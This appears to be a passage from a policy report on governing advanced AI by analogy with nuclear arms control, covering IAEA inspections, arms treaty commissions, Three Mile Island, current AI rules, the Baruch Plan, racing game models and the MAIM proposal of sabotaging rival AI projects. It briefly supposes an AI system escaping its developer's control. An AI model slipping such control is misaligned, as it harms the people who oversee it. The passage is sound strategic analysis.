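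The warning also has to come before training ends, because someone can copy the weights within hours of completion. Inspectors who visited monthly would have at least two chances to notice 3,200 missing chips during a 90-day run. A year later, the same chips could train an equivalent model in 30 days if efficiency had risen threefold, or in 15 days if it had risen sixfold. Inspectors might then find the chips missing only after the model was complete.

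## Can institutions change as fast as the technology?

Because developers need less compute every year to reach the same AI ability, a compute threshold starts to go out of date as soon as it takes effect. Somebody has to keep revising it, along with the test methods and security rules that go with it. An adaptive institution is one that can change its rules when the technology or the evidence changes. It needs four things:

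- a way to notice failure, including failures that the people it supervises would rather hide
- authority to change its rules without negotiating a new treaty or law each time
- technical staff who can work out what the new rules should be
- protection against pressure to loosen the rules

Speed and protection can conflict, since a body that can tighten a limit within a month can usually relax it within a month too.

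### How inspectors missed Iraq's bomb programme

Until 1991, IAEA inspectors checked the sites and material that a government had declared. Iraq had belonged to the NPT since 1969, and inspectors went twice a year to its Tuwaitha research centre to see two reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. Thome (1992) writes that these occupied not much more than a quarter of the site. Thome later worked on the IAEA team that uncovered the rest. An inspector told PNNL, an American national laboratory, that earth banks 30 to 40 metres high surrounded Tuwaitha and that nobody on the visits knew what was happening behind them.

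On 27 November 1990, nearly four months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the IAEA announced that it could account for all the safeguarded material in Iraq, according to Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament. The announcement did not cover material that Iraq hadn't declared.

The IAEA found out that its inspection system was failing only because of the Gulf War, after which the UN Security Council obliged Iraq to let inspectors search far more widely. Iraq's declaration of April 1991 listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and one uranium plant elsewhere. It left out the plants for enriching uranium with electromagnets and the site for developing a nuclear weapon, according to an IAEA text posted online by the Federation of American Scientists. In June, inspectors photographed lorries taking equipment away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. On 18 July, the IAEA's Board of Governors,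 made up of 35 member states, passed a resolution on Iraq's breach of its agreement.

### Six years to write new powers

| What changed | When | Time since July 1991 | Whose consent it needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Board confirmed that inspectors must check whether declarations are complete as well as correct | February 1992 | 7 months | The Board |
| Inspectors began using new techniques under their existing powers | January 1996 | 4½ years | The Board, after consulting governments |
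| The Board approved a model Additional Protocol with new powers | May 1997 | 5 years 10 months | The Board |
| 140 states had both the protocol and a full safeguards agreement in force | June 2026 | Almost 35 years | Each state separately |

The first change was quick because the Board only had to interpret an existing text. *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards* (Rockwood, 2013) explains that the Board found the duty to check that states' declarations were complete in the standard agreement of the early 1970s. The IAEA had therefore held this authority for about twenty years but made little use of it. An article in the IAEA's own bulletin calls the failure to look for undeclared activity a mistake "of the whole community".

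The new techniques included environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces and test the dust for traces of uranium or plutonium. By June 1997, inspectors had taken samples at eight enrichment plants in five states and at 39 shielded laboratories in 26 states, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997). The IAEA also had staff who could test remote cameras and unannounced visits before it relied on them.

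Writing new powers took longer. Staff drafted several versions, and then representatives of 61 states went through the text article by article in four sessions between July 1996 and April 1997. They had to balance inspectors' need for access against commercial secrets and constitutional limits on searches. Where a state has a protocol in force, inspectors may now:

- obtain information about every stage of its nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, and visit these places
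- enter any building on a nuclear site, normally with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for an inspection
- ask about nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and about the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment
- take environmental samples away from declared sites
- get visas valid for repeated visits over at least a year

But the protocol is voluntary. The NPT requires states without nuclear weapons to accept a safeguards agreement, but not the protocol's additional powers. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* counted 47 states that had a full agreement but no protocol in force at the end of 2024. According to Hiroshima for Peace, Brazil opposes making the protocol the standard for safeguards. The Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna told the IAEA's Board in June 2026 that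 without a protocol, the agency can't give credible assurance that a state has no undeclared nuclear activity. Many of the 47 states have hardly any nuclear industry, so counting states overstates the gap.

Even willing governments were slow to act. Diamond's *IAEA Approves '93+2' Protocol; Awaits Adoption by Member-States* reports that the day after the Board's vote in 1997, the White House promised to accept all the new measures except where they touched national security. The American protocol did not take effect until January 2009. The Board approved Algeria's protocol in 2004, but Algeria did not sign it until 2018 and had not brought it into force by the end of 2024, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024). A state can also stop applying the protocol, as Iran did in 2021.

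The IAEA had similar trouble closing a smaller loophole. From 1974, states with little nuclear material could postpone most of the checks in their safeguards agreements. In 2005, its Board decided that this was a weakness and approved a stricter text. But 15 states still had the old text at the end of 2024, according to the IAEA.

The protocol's annexes, which list the activities and equipment that states must report, are much easier to update than the rest of it. The Board can amend these lists on the advice of an expert group, and the amendment binds every state with a protocol after four months, without another signature. If AI training becomes three times as efficient each year, training an equally capable model will take about 30 percent less compute after four months. Over the 5 years and 10 months it took to produce the protocol, the same rate would cut the compute needed by a factor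 of about 600, if it lasted that long. An AI treaty would therefore do better to put its compute threshold in an annex of this kind than in the main text.

### Disputes that treaty commissions could and couldn't settle

The superpowers had no board to interpret their treaties, so they set up consultative commissions, standing bodies in which the parties settle doubts and adjust procedures in private. The first began work in Geneva under the missile agreements of 1972. Both sides had to agree to every decision.

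One early dispute concerned a Soviet radar. The 1972 treaty on missile defence barred both sides from testing air-defence equipment against long-range missiles, because a network of such equipment might become a secret missile shield. In 1973 and 1974, American intelligence saw signs that the radar of a Soviet anti-aircraft system, the SA-5, was tracking missiles in flight. American officials raised this in the commission in 1975. The Soviet side denied breaking the treaty, but the activity soon stopped. In 1978, the two governments agreed on a more precise definition of a forbidden test, and Moscow never had to admit anything in public.

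The INF Treaty of 1987 had a similar commission, which worked out many of the details of inspection. It failed to resolve a dispute over the 9M729, a Russian cruise missile. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched missile that could fly more than the permitted 500 kilometres. The commission, which had not met since 2003, discussed the matter in 2016 and 2017, while Russia first denied having such a missile and then said its range was within the limit. Inspectors couldn't help, because the treaty had provided for inspections only until 2001. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019.

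The Soviet Union could stop using the SA-5 radar in this way without giving up much, whereas Russia wanted the 9M729 enough to deploy it. Perkovich writes in *No Losers* that cheating may be a sign that the military balance has shifted since a treaty was negotiated, and suggests that Russia may have seen the INF Treaty this way. A commission can clarify what a limit means, but it can do little when a government no longer wants the limit. Perkovich also notes that the United States has tended to leave agreements openly, including some that the other side was keeping.

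A third possible outcome is that a treaty survives a dispute its commission cannot resolve, which allows new leaders to return to compliance later. In 1983, American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the 1972 treaty did not allow one. Years of complaints in the commission achieved nothing, but the treaty was still in force in 1989, when Gorbachev's government admitted the breach and agreed to demolish the radar.

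### How New START ended

New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. It allowed each side 18 inspections a year, and the two countries carried out 328 in all. The treaty's commission could change technical procedures without sending the treaty back for ratification.

In March 2020, the United States and Russia suspended inspections under New START because of Covid-19, at first only until May, but inspections never resumed. In 2021, the two countries extended the treaty by five years, the longest extension it permitted. They were discussing how to restart inspections when Russia invaded Ukraine. In August 2022, Russia barred inspectors from its sites, saying that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from working in America. That November, it called off a meeting of the treaty's commission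 in Cairo a day before it was due to open.

President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023 but said Russia would keep to the treaty's limits on warheads. The United States then stopped sharing data as well. In September 2025, Putin offered to observe the limits for another year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. The two governments never reached an agreement, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. By then, inspectors had not visited a missile base for almost six of the treaty's fifteen years.

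The commission had the experts and the authority to adapt inspections to a pandemic or a travel ban, but it had no way to make Russia attend. The governments' decision to pause inspections also made Russia's later refusal easier. Restarting them required both sides to agree, so a side that didn't want inspections could prevent them by doing nothing.

### What American reactor operators learned from Three Mile Island

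Regulators of private companies have an advantage over treaty bodies, because a government can change the rules for its own industry without asking a rival. But they may still fail to notice a problem. On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the system had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half the reactor core melted, though little radiation escaped.

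Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made the same mistake. Their reactor was running at low power, and they found the problem in time. An engineer at the company that built both reactors urged it to warn other operators, but no clear warning reached Three Mile Island.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a reform plan in May 1980, fourteen months after the Three Mile Island accident. It strengthened operator training and required plants to review the design of their control rooms and improve their emergency planning. The commission also set up an office to study equipment failures and mistakes across all plants.

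The industry created its own watchdog, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in December 1979. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each plant about every two years and give it a grade. The grades are confidential, but chief executives hear them in front of one another, and the industry's insurer considers them when it sets premiums. Operators also have a financial reason to care about safety at other companies' plants, because American law has, since 1975, required every reactor owner to help pay for a serious accident at any other plant if the damage exceeds that plant's own insurance.

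Reactor performance improved greatly. In 1980, American reactors generated about 56 percent of the electricity they could have produced by running all year at full power, and since the early 2000s the figure has been around 90 percent. Sudden automatic shutdowns at a typical reactor fell from about seven a year to fewer than one. But nobody can say how much INPO contributed. Government rules changed at the same time, owners had strong financial reasons to keep their plants running, and every American operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with.

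The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is better evidence of how INPO's influence worked. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little result. In March 1987, the government regulator closed the plant after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's directors a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives left in 1988. Criticism from peers became effective once the regulator had shown it would shut a plant.

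The regulator has also given in to commercial pressure. In 2001, it thought part of the reactor at Davis-Besse might be cracking and wanted an inspection by the end of the year. But it let the owner run the plant until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The regulator's inspector general concluded that the agency had agreed to the delay largely to save the owner money.

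The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) recommends a central federal framework for AI and praises the Atomic Energy Commission, which was the sole overseer of the early nuclear industry. The commission also had to promote nuclear power, and Congress split it up in 1974 because that role conflicted with regulating the industry. An AI regulator ordered to help American companies win a race would face a similar conflict.

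AI companies would find it harder to set up a body like INPO, the safety institute that US reactor owners founded in 1979, than those owners did. Most electricity companies then had regional monopolies, so they could share safety lessons without losing customers, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers. AI developers also don't have to pay for one another's accidents, as reactor owners do. A compulsory insurance pool would give them a financial reason to watch each other, though insurers would struggle to price harms with so little history.

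### AI rules by the same four parts

| Rule | Who would notice failure | Who can change it | Technical staff | What resists loosening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU compute threshold | Developers reporting serious incidents, and a panel of scientists | The European Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object | The Commission's AI Office, with outside experts | Two institutions can block a change, but they can also amend the law |
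| California's 2025 law | Developers reporting incidents, and whistle-blowers | The state legislature, with yearly advice from a state department | State officials | Any change needs a new law, but Congress could override the state |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | The company's own tests and some outside reviewers | The company's board | The company's researchers | Public criticism and the company's internal checks |
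| White House accord | An internal team, and an auditor working with each company | The companies that signed | The companies and their auditors | Public criticism |

The European rule comes closest to the IAEA's annex procedure. The Commission can amend the threshold of 10²⁵ operations to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' Council objects within three months, and either body can extend that period to six. If training efficiency triples each year, it grows by a factor of about 1.7 in six months, so the procedure is fast enough provided officials start promptly. The Commission can also apply the stricter duties to a model below the threshold if it judges the model just as capable.

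The rest of the law has been less stable. Companies were due to meet its rules for "high-risk" AI, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026. In July, the EU postponed most of these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, but it did not change the compute threshold. Companies faced a real difficulty because the technical standards they needed were not ready, though the industry had also lobbied hard for a delay.

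Anthropic can revise its policy much faster than the EU can revise its rules. In its first scaling policy, from September 2023, the company promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In May 2025, about a week before it first applied its next level of security to a model, it narrowed the kinds of insider theft that level had to prevent. In February 2026, it rewrote the whole policy and dropped the promise to pause in cases where it lacks a significant lead over competitors. It argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. Although the new version weakens the company's commitments, it adds regular risk reports and a public plan for safety work, which may help outsiders learn more about the company.

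American states have moved more towards requiring AI developers to disclose information than towards inspecting them. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required yearly independent audits of the largest developers, but the governor vetoed it. The law that followed in 2025 requires developers to publish their safety policies and say how they use outside evaluators, but it doesn't require an audit. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Such laws are harder to rewrite than a company policy, but they face federal pressure. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

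The federal government chose a voluntary approach. In September 2026, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance presented the accord as a preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and use, and to have both an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator check those controls. An independent committee of its board then receives the findings and makes sure problems are fixed.

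Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord is not a law and provides for no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore pass audits of very different strictness. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and INPO also began as a voluntary group. But INPO's members had just seen a reactor melt down and knew a regulator could close their plants.

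Follow-up over the next two months dealt more with organisation than enforcement. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The law firm contrasts the accord with a June order that set up voluntary government checks on frontier models before their release. It thinks the White House then moved away from such checks and towards what Trump called "self-policing". OpenAI's call in November for common limits suggests that at least one signatory thought the accord was incomplete.

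### When flexibility becomes retreat

An institution can sometimes loosen a rule without weakening oversight. In the 1990s, the IAEA cut the number of inspections it carried out in Western Europe by sharing work with Euratom, the European inspectorate, while still reaching its own conclusions. It also tested remote cameras and sensors in Switzerland and the United States before planning to use them widely. The agency had reason to believe it would still detect a diversion of nuclear material with fewer visits.

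At Davis-Besse, the regulator also relaxed a demand, but it had learned nothing that made the reactor look safer. The only reason to wait was the cost to the owner. This suggests judging changes to AI rules by the reasons for them. A developer adapts its rules when it drops a test because a better one has replaced it, or because trials show that the feared ability is harmless. Dropping the test is a retreat if the danger is the same as before and only the cost or the competition has changed.

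By this standard, Anthropic's change to its pause promise was a retreat, even if the company was right that pausing alone would not make the world safer. It justified the change by its competitors' behaviour, and each competitor can do the same. OpenAI had already reserved the right in April 2025 to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable ones. If every company's restraint depends on the others, one careless developer can give them all a reason to abandon it. The European delay is a mixed case. The missing standards were a practical obstacle that outsiders could check, and the new deadlines are fixed, but people affected by the software have to wait longer for protection.

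The inspections that never resumed under New START suggest that any relaxation of oversight should end on a set date unless the responsible body votes to renew it. People who want it to continue would then have to make their case again. Lawmakers can also let a regulator tighten a threshold quickly but require outside review before it relaxes one.

A rule that is easier to tighten than to loosen also has drawbacks. Some critics of American nuclear regulation blame decades of accumulated requirements for making reactors too expensive to build, although orders for new reactors had collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident. In May 2025, Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to overhaul its rules within 18 months, and in June he dismissed one of its commissioners before the commissioner's term ended. If a regulator can't drop obsolete rules through its own procedures and the government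 drops them instead, the regulator may lose some of its independence.

A compute threshold could become too high or too low over time. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, but regulators may also want to raise it if more and more harmless models exceed it and take up inspectors' time. To tell which change is needed, regulators would have to test models on both sides of the threshold, including some that no one is yet legally required to hand over.

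## Would rivals have reason to accept limits?

Even a well-designed institution like New START's commission achieves little if a major power would rather have no limits. In 1946, the United States offered to put the atomic bomb under international control, and the Soviet Union rejected the offer. The implications for AI depend on why it did so.

### The plans of 1946

The American offer went through several versions. In November 1945, Vannevar Bush proposed that governments first share scientific knowledge and then admit United Nations inspectors, with the United States turning its bombs to peaceful uses last. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, adopted a version of this plan after finding that the bomb gave him no leverage in talks with Moscow. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes most of the early proposals as short on detail, partly because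 few officials had known about the bomb before Hiroshima. In December, Stalin agreed to a UN commission on atomic energy, and the General Assembly created it the next month.

Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, describes how the US government prepared for the commission. Dean Acheson of the State Department chaired a committee, while a board of consultants did the technical work. David Lilienthal, head of a public power company, led the board, which included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed Los Alamos. They finished the Acheson-Lilienthal report in March 1946.

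The consultants had ruled out inspection alone, so they wanted a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, to own all uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. It would also do research, including on weapons. Countries could still have nuclear power stations, using fuel from the authority. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that if the arrangement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil, none would gain a large advantage.

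The plan depended on the consultants' untested idea that adding another isotope to reactor fuel would make the fuel useless for bombs but still usable for power. The consultants admitted that a country with enough engineering skill might reverse the process. Other scientists criticised the idea within weeks, and it has never worked as the consultants hoped.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to represent the United States on the commission, largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report and changed the plan. He called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, possibly including atomic attack. He also wanted to abolish the veto of the Security Council's permanent members over atomic matters. Baruch presented his plan on 14 June, and five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei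 Gromyko, responded with a different plan.

| Question | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would run dangerous work? | An international authority | The same authority, but private companies would mine and refine uranium | Individual states, which could not make bombs |
| When would America give up its bombs? | At the end | At the end | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
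| What would Moscow give up early? | Information about its nuclear sites, in stages | Information about its resources, in a survey at the start | The right to make bombs |
| Who would punish a violation? | Left open | The UN, with no veto | Each country, under its own laws |

Each side wanted the other to make the first important concession. Under the Baruch Plan, Moscow would have revealed its uranium resources while the United States went on making bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its science and of its uranium. Washington wanted it to give up both before deciding whether to proceed. The Soviet plan was just as one-sided. It would have required the United States to destroy its bombs within months and relied on each government to punish its own violations.

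The survey would also have been dangerous for Moscow. Several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and one obstacle was that the United States didn't know where to aim. Information about Soviet mines and factories would have helped it find targets.

Baruch argued most about the veto, which Zaidi and Dafoe consider strategically worthless. As Acheson, Wallace and others said at the time, if a great power broke the treaty, the only serious response would be to threaten war, and no voting rule could prevent the other powers from doing so. But Baruch had told the American public that the issue was vital, which left him little room to compromise.

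By the middle of 1946, the American government had given up hope of agreement, and both sides were negotiating largely for propaganda. That December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. According to Wu, the commission admitted in May 1948 that it had reached a stalemate, and the talks stopped in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet nuclear test. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had slowed its nuclear programme during the talks.

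### Why the talks failed

One explanation is that Stalin would have refused any plan. After August 1945 he was fully committed to building a bomb. He opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil, and he seems not to have feared an arms race, because he expected to catch up or to compensate with larger conventional forces. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb, but added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his either. The remark therefore doesn't show what Stalin would have done if he had expected the Americans to disarm. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that historians have written much less about the Soviet side than about the American one.

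Others blame the terms, which would have preserved the American lead for years. The Soviet press objected that the United States could keep making bombs during most of the transition. Soviet officials also expected Washington and its allies to dominate any international authority. The physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, predicted that it would really be American. These objections were reasonable, but they don't show that the Soviet Union would have accepted better terms. Stalin had agreed to create the commission when the Americans were proposing looser stages, but creating it committed him to nothing.

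A third explanation is that secrecy and domestic politics produced a bad American policy. In January 1946, one group of military planners assumed that the United States had 196 atomic bombs, when it had about seven. Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 to learn how few there were. Many officials also thought the Soviet Union was too backward to build a bomb soon. General Groves later likened Soviet industry to an ox-cart and American industry to a car. The scientists who best understood the subject spent much of 1946 fighting over whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy at home.

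Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", because so many things stood in the way of agreement. They doubt that better-informed policymaking would have been enough. They list other changes that might have been enough, including a different Soviet leader, fewer conflicts over Europe and Asia, and a closer balance of military power.

The evidence about Stalin is the strongest of the three, but the American mistakes help explain why the United States offered so little. A government has little reason to accept a limit today if it expects to be stronger in five years, and both governments expected that. American officials overestimated how long their nuclear monopoly would last, and Stalin was confident of ending it.

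If Stalin would have refused any terms, fairer ones would not have saved the talks. They would only have made it harder for him to refuse without embarrassment. That possibility weakens the lesson Boudreaux and colleagues draw for AI about not locking in one country's lead.

### Was mutual vulnerability necessary?

The agreements of the 1960s and 1970s came when the two powers were much more evenly matched. By then each could survive a surprise attack with enough weapons left to do the other unacceptable harm. This mutual vulnerability made a larger arsenal less useful, because neither side could use it to win a war. The 1972 treaty on missile defence preserved it by barring each side from shielding its whole territory against the other's missiles.

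According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT also became possible only once the superpowers were mutually vulnerable and saw a shared interest in keeping the bomb from spreading. They infer that a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of "AI stability" and of what they would gain from restraint.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), by two researchers at an American national laboratory, gives a similar account but adds that mutual vulnerability alone was not enough to bring about arms control. After the American advantage had largely gone, both powers kept looking for an edge through larger weapons, more warheads on each missile and better defences. The paper attributes arms control to the instability this caused.

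A few cases show how loosely vulnerability and agreement go together.

| Case | Could each side do the other unacceptable harm? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Great-power navies, 1922 | No | They limited battleships |
| Superpowers in Antarctica, 1959 | Not equally | They banned military bases there and allowed inspections |
| Superpowers, 1967 | Yes | Moscow rejected an American proposal to limit missile defences |
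| Superpowers, 1972 | Yes | They limited missile launchers and missile defences |
| India and Pakistan since 1998 | Yes | They exchange lists of nuclear sites but have no limits on their arsenals |
| United States and Russia since February 2026 | Yes | They have no treaty limiting long-range nuclear forces |

The list is short and hand-picked, but one counterexample is enough to show that a condition isn't necessary. The naval powers of 1922 could not quickly destroy one another. They agreed because battleships were ruinously expensive and each power expected the others to match whatever it built. In Antarctica there was little to fight over. The last two rows show that mutual vulnerability doesn't guarantee agreement either.

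In the successful cases, neither side expected a lasting, decisive gain from continuing to compete. Mutual vulnerability was a strong reason to believe this about nuclear arsenals, but budgets or geography can be reason enough for other weapons. The NPT also required less of the superpowers than a limit on their own forces, because they could oppose new nuclear states while still adding to their own arsenals. A brief from the Quincy Institute treats arms control between the superpowers and joint action against the spread of nuclear weapons as separate types of cooperation.

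AI rivals may therefore not have to wait until they are equally strong before accepting limits. They would need to agree on roughly how much a lead is worth, and they have little theory to help them. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* says that no other body of strategic thought matches nuclear deterrence theory on questions such as mutual vulnerability. Fujimoto and Benz accept that it may be too early for AI arms control. They suggest starting with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without setting limits.

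### When a lead is worth racing for

A simple game shows why the value of a lead matters. Two governments each choose whether to race for more powerful AI or to hold back. Racing lowers a government's payoff by 2. Each government that races also adds to the risk of an accident, and that added risk lowers each government's payoff by 1. If only one races, it gains a lead and the other falls behind, but if both race, neither gets ahead. The numbers are invented, and the table shows the payoffs for one government.

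| What the governments do | Small, temporary lead (leader gains 1, the other loses 1) | Falling behind hurts more (leader gains 1, the other loses 6) | Decisive lead (leader gains 10, the other loses 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| This one races alone | −2 | −2 | 7 |
| Its rival races alone | −2 | −7 | −11 |
| Both race | −4 | −4 | −4 |

If a lead is small and temporary, a government does better to hold back no matter what its rival does. It only has to understand its own interest correctly, so it doesn't need a treaty or inspectors.

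If a lead is decisive, each side does better by racing whatever its rival does, and both end up with −4 although both would prefer 0. A treaty would be hard to keep here, because each side would gain 7 by cheating successfully. Neither side could easily promise to be generous if it won, because nobody could hold it to that promise afterwards.

Inspection helps most in the middle column. There, a government wants to hold back if its rival does, but would rather race than fall behind. Reliable evidence that the rival is holding back can therefore prevent a race that neither wants.

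A government doesn't have to be sure that a lead would be decisive before it decides to race. Suppose it puts the chance at *p* and thinks the lead will otherwise be small. Racing alone then pays if

$$1+9p-3>0$$

which is true once *p* is above about 22 percent. Officials who think a decisive lead unlikely may still recommend a race.

Fear of accidents has the opposite effect. If each government that raced added an accident risk that made the outcome worse for both governments by 9 instead of 1, racing alone for a decisive lead would be worth 10 − 2 − 9, or −1, and holding back would be better whatever the rival did. But both governments would have to believe the risk was this large, because one that trusted its own engineers to prevent accidents would still race.

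The game leaves out companies, third countries and later rounds. It is mainly useful for showing that the disagreement about AI is largely over which column applies.

Horowitz and Kahn argue in AI Frontiers that AI's value rises by degrees, which points to the left-hand column. Competitors have also matched new models quickly, suggesting that leads are short. Zaidi and Dafoe, however, see no obvious point at which more AI would stop being strategically useful. The usual argument that a lead could be decisive is that AI systems might take over AI research, and whoever was ahead would then extend their lead every month. A gap of a few months would matter much more than it does today.

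Nuclear weapons may limit how much an AI lead is worth. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. If he is right, the country leading in AI could become richer and stronger in many ways but still couldn't attack a nuclear power without risking its own cities. The argument would fail if AI could find every hidden submarine and mobile missile, or intercept nearly everything fired in retaliation.

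In the same collection, Sarah Kreps suggests that faster AI progress might make rivals more stable. She thinks much of the danger comes from the long period in which nobody knows what advanced AI will be able to do, and faster progress would end that period sooner. This works only if what the rivals learn is reassuring. If they learned instead that a lead was decisive, both governments would move to the right-hand column.

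### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to discourage an AI race even if a lead would be decisive. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, summarise it as preventive sabotage by rivals against any state that aggressively seeks to dominate AI alone.

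The argument is that a government has a strong reason to stop a rival that is close to superintelligence. The rival might lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and perhaps be able to dominate everyone else. The threatened government might begin with spying and covert interference in the training run, then attack the data centre's computers or power supply, and bomb the site as a last resort. A government that expects this response has less reason to start such a project.

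In the right-hand column of the table, racing alone is worth 7. If sabotage destroys the lead with probability *s*, racing alone is worth 10(1 − *s*) − 3, which falls below zero when *s* is above 70 percent. The more decisive superintelligence is, the more reliable the threat of sabotage has to be. If the lead were worth 100 instead of 10, sabotage would have to succeed more than 97 percent of the time.

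Ending an AI project through sabotage would be hard. The computer worm Stuxnet wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, yet Iran later had many more. Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) can answer that sabotage only needs to delay a project. A few months might let a rival catch up, and then neither would have a lead.

MAIM also requires a government to act before the danger appears, based on its own judgment of what a rival's computers are doing, whereas a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack. Large data centres are easy to see, but better algorithms are not, and developers need fewer chips every year for the same result. Governments would also have to agree, or guess, how much progress counts as a bid for dominance. To address these problems, the proposal calls for making data centres easier to observe and stating in advance which actions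 would lead to which responses. Both steps would require some of the cooperation that deterrence was meant to replace.

The American nuclear monopoly is a useful test because the United States had a motive for a preventive attack and the Soviet Union could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons. Supporters of attacking or threatening to attack included senior generals, newspaper columnists and the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why the United States did not attack. The public was tired of war, officials were overconfident about their lead, and planners couldn't find the targets. The United States also had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 a year later. An attack would probably have led to a general war in which the Soviet army occupied much of Europe.

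A preventive attack on an American or Chinese data centre would be riskier, because the victim would have nuclear weapons. Defenders of MAIM can reply that a cyberattack on a cooling system is much less likely to start a war than the bombing of a city. This is probably true of small acts of sabotage, but the damage they do is also the easiest to repair. A target might also respond by hiding its project, moving it underground or hurrying to finish.

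Hatz describes a 2022 proposal by Baum and colleagues, who suggest that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each credibly threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. If those threats worked, they would discourage the sabotage on which MAIM depends.

Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* recommends MAIM together with non-proliferation and more American chip-making, the last because the United States relies on Taiwan for its AI chips. But MAIM works only if each side's project stays vulnerable, and protecting the chip supply would make an American project harder to stop. A country can still want both deterrence and resilience, as the superpowers did when they wanted missile defences.

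Some RAND researchers have looked for less dangerous arrangements. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances between rivals and greater resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to concentrate on avoiding a strategic disaster however AI develops, rather than trying to win the race or slow it. Unlike a treaty, this strategy can begin without a rival's consent, but it would not stop the race.

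MAIM is more convincing as a description of what frightened governments might do than as a system they could rely on. If leaders in Washington and Beijing already expect sabotage, they have a reason to negotiate before either side feels forced to try it.

### What an alarming event changes

Governments did not seriously discuss international control of the atom until the destruction of Hiroshima made the danger obvious. Zaidi and Dafoe say that the bomb's spectacular effect made radical proposals politically possible. They also point to the recent end of a terrible war, the new international institutions that governments were already creating, and the campaign for control by the scientists who had built the bomb. Even so, American hopes for an agreement lasted less than a year.

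Hiroshima also spurred the Soviet bomb programme. In terms of the game, it made the weapon seem more valuable to have as well as more frightening.

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the leaders of both superpowers learned how easily they might lose control of events. President Kennedy later put the odds that it would have ended in war at between one in three and even, according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen. Neither side had gained a new weapon, so the crisis mainly increased the harm leaders expected from continuing as before.

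| Event | What it demonstrated | Early response | First binding limit on the leading powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, August 1945 | A new weapon worked | UN commission, January 1946 | Partial test ban, August 1963 |
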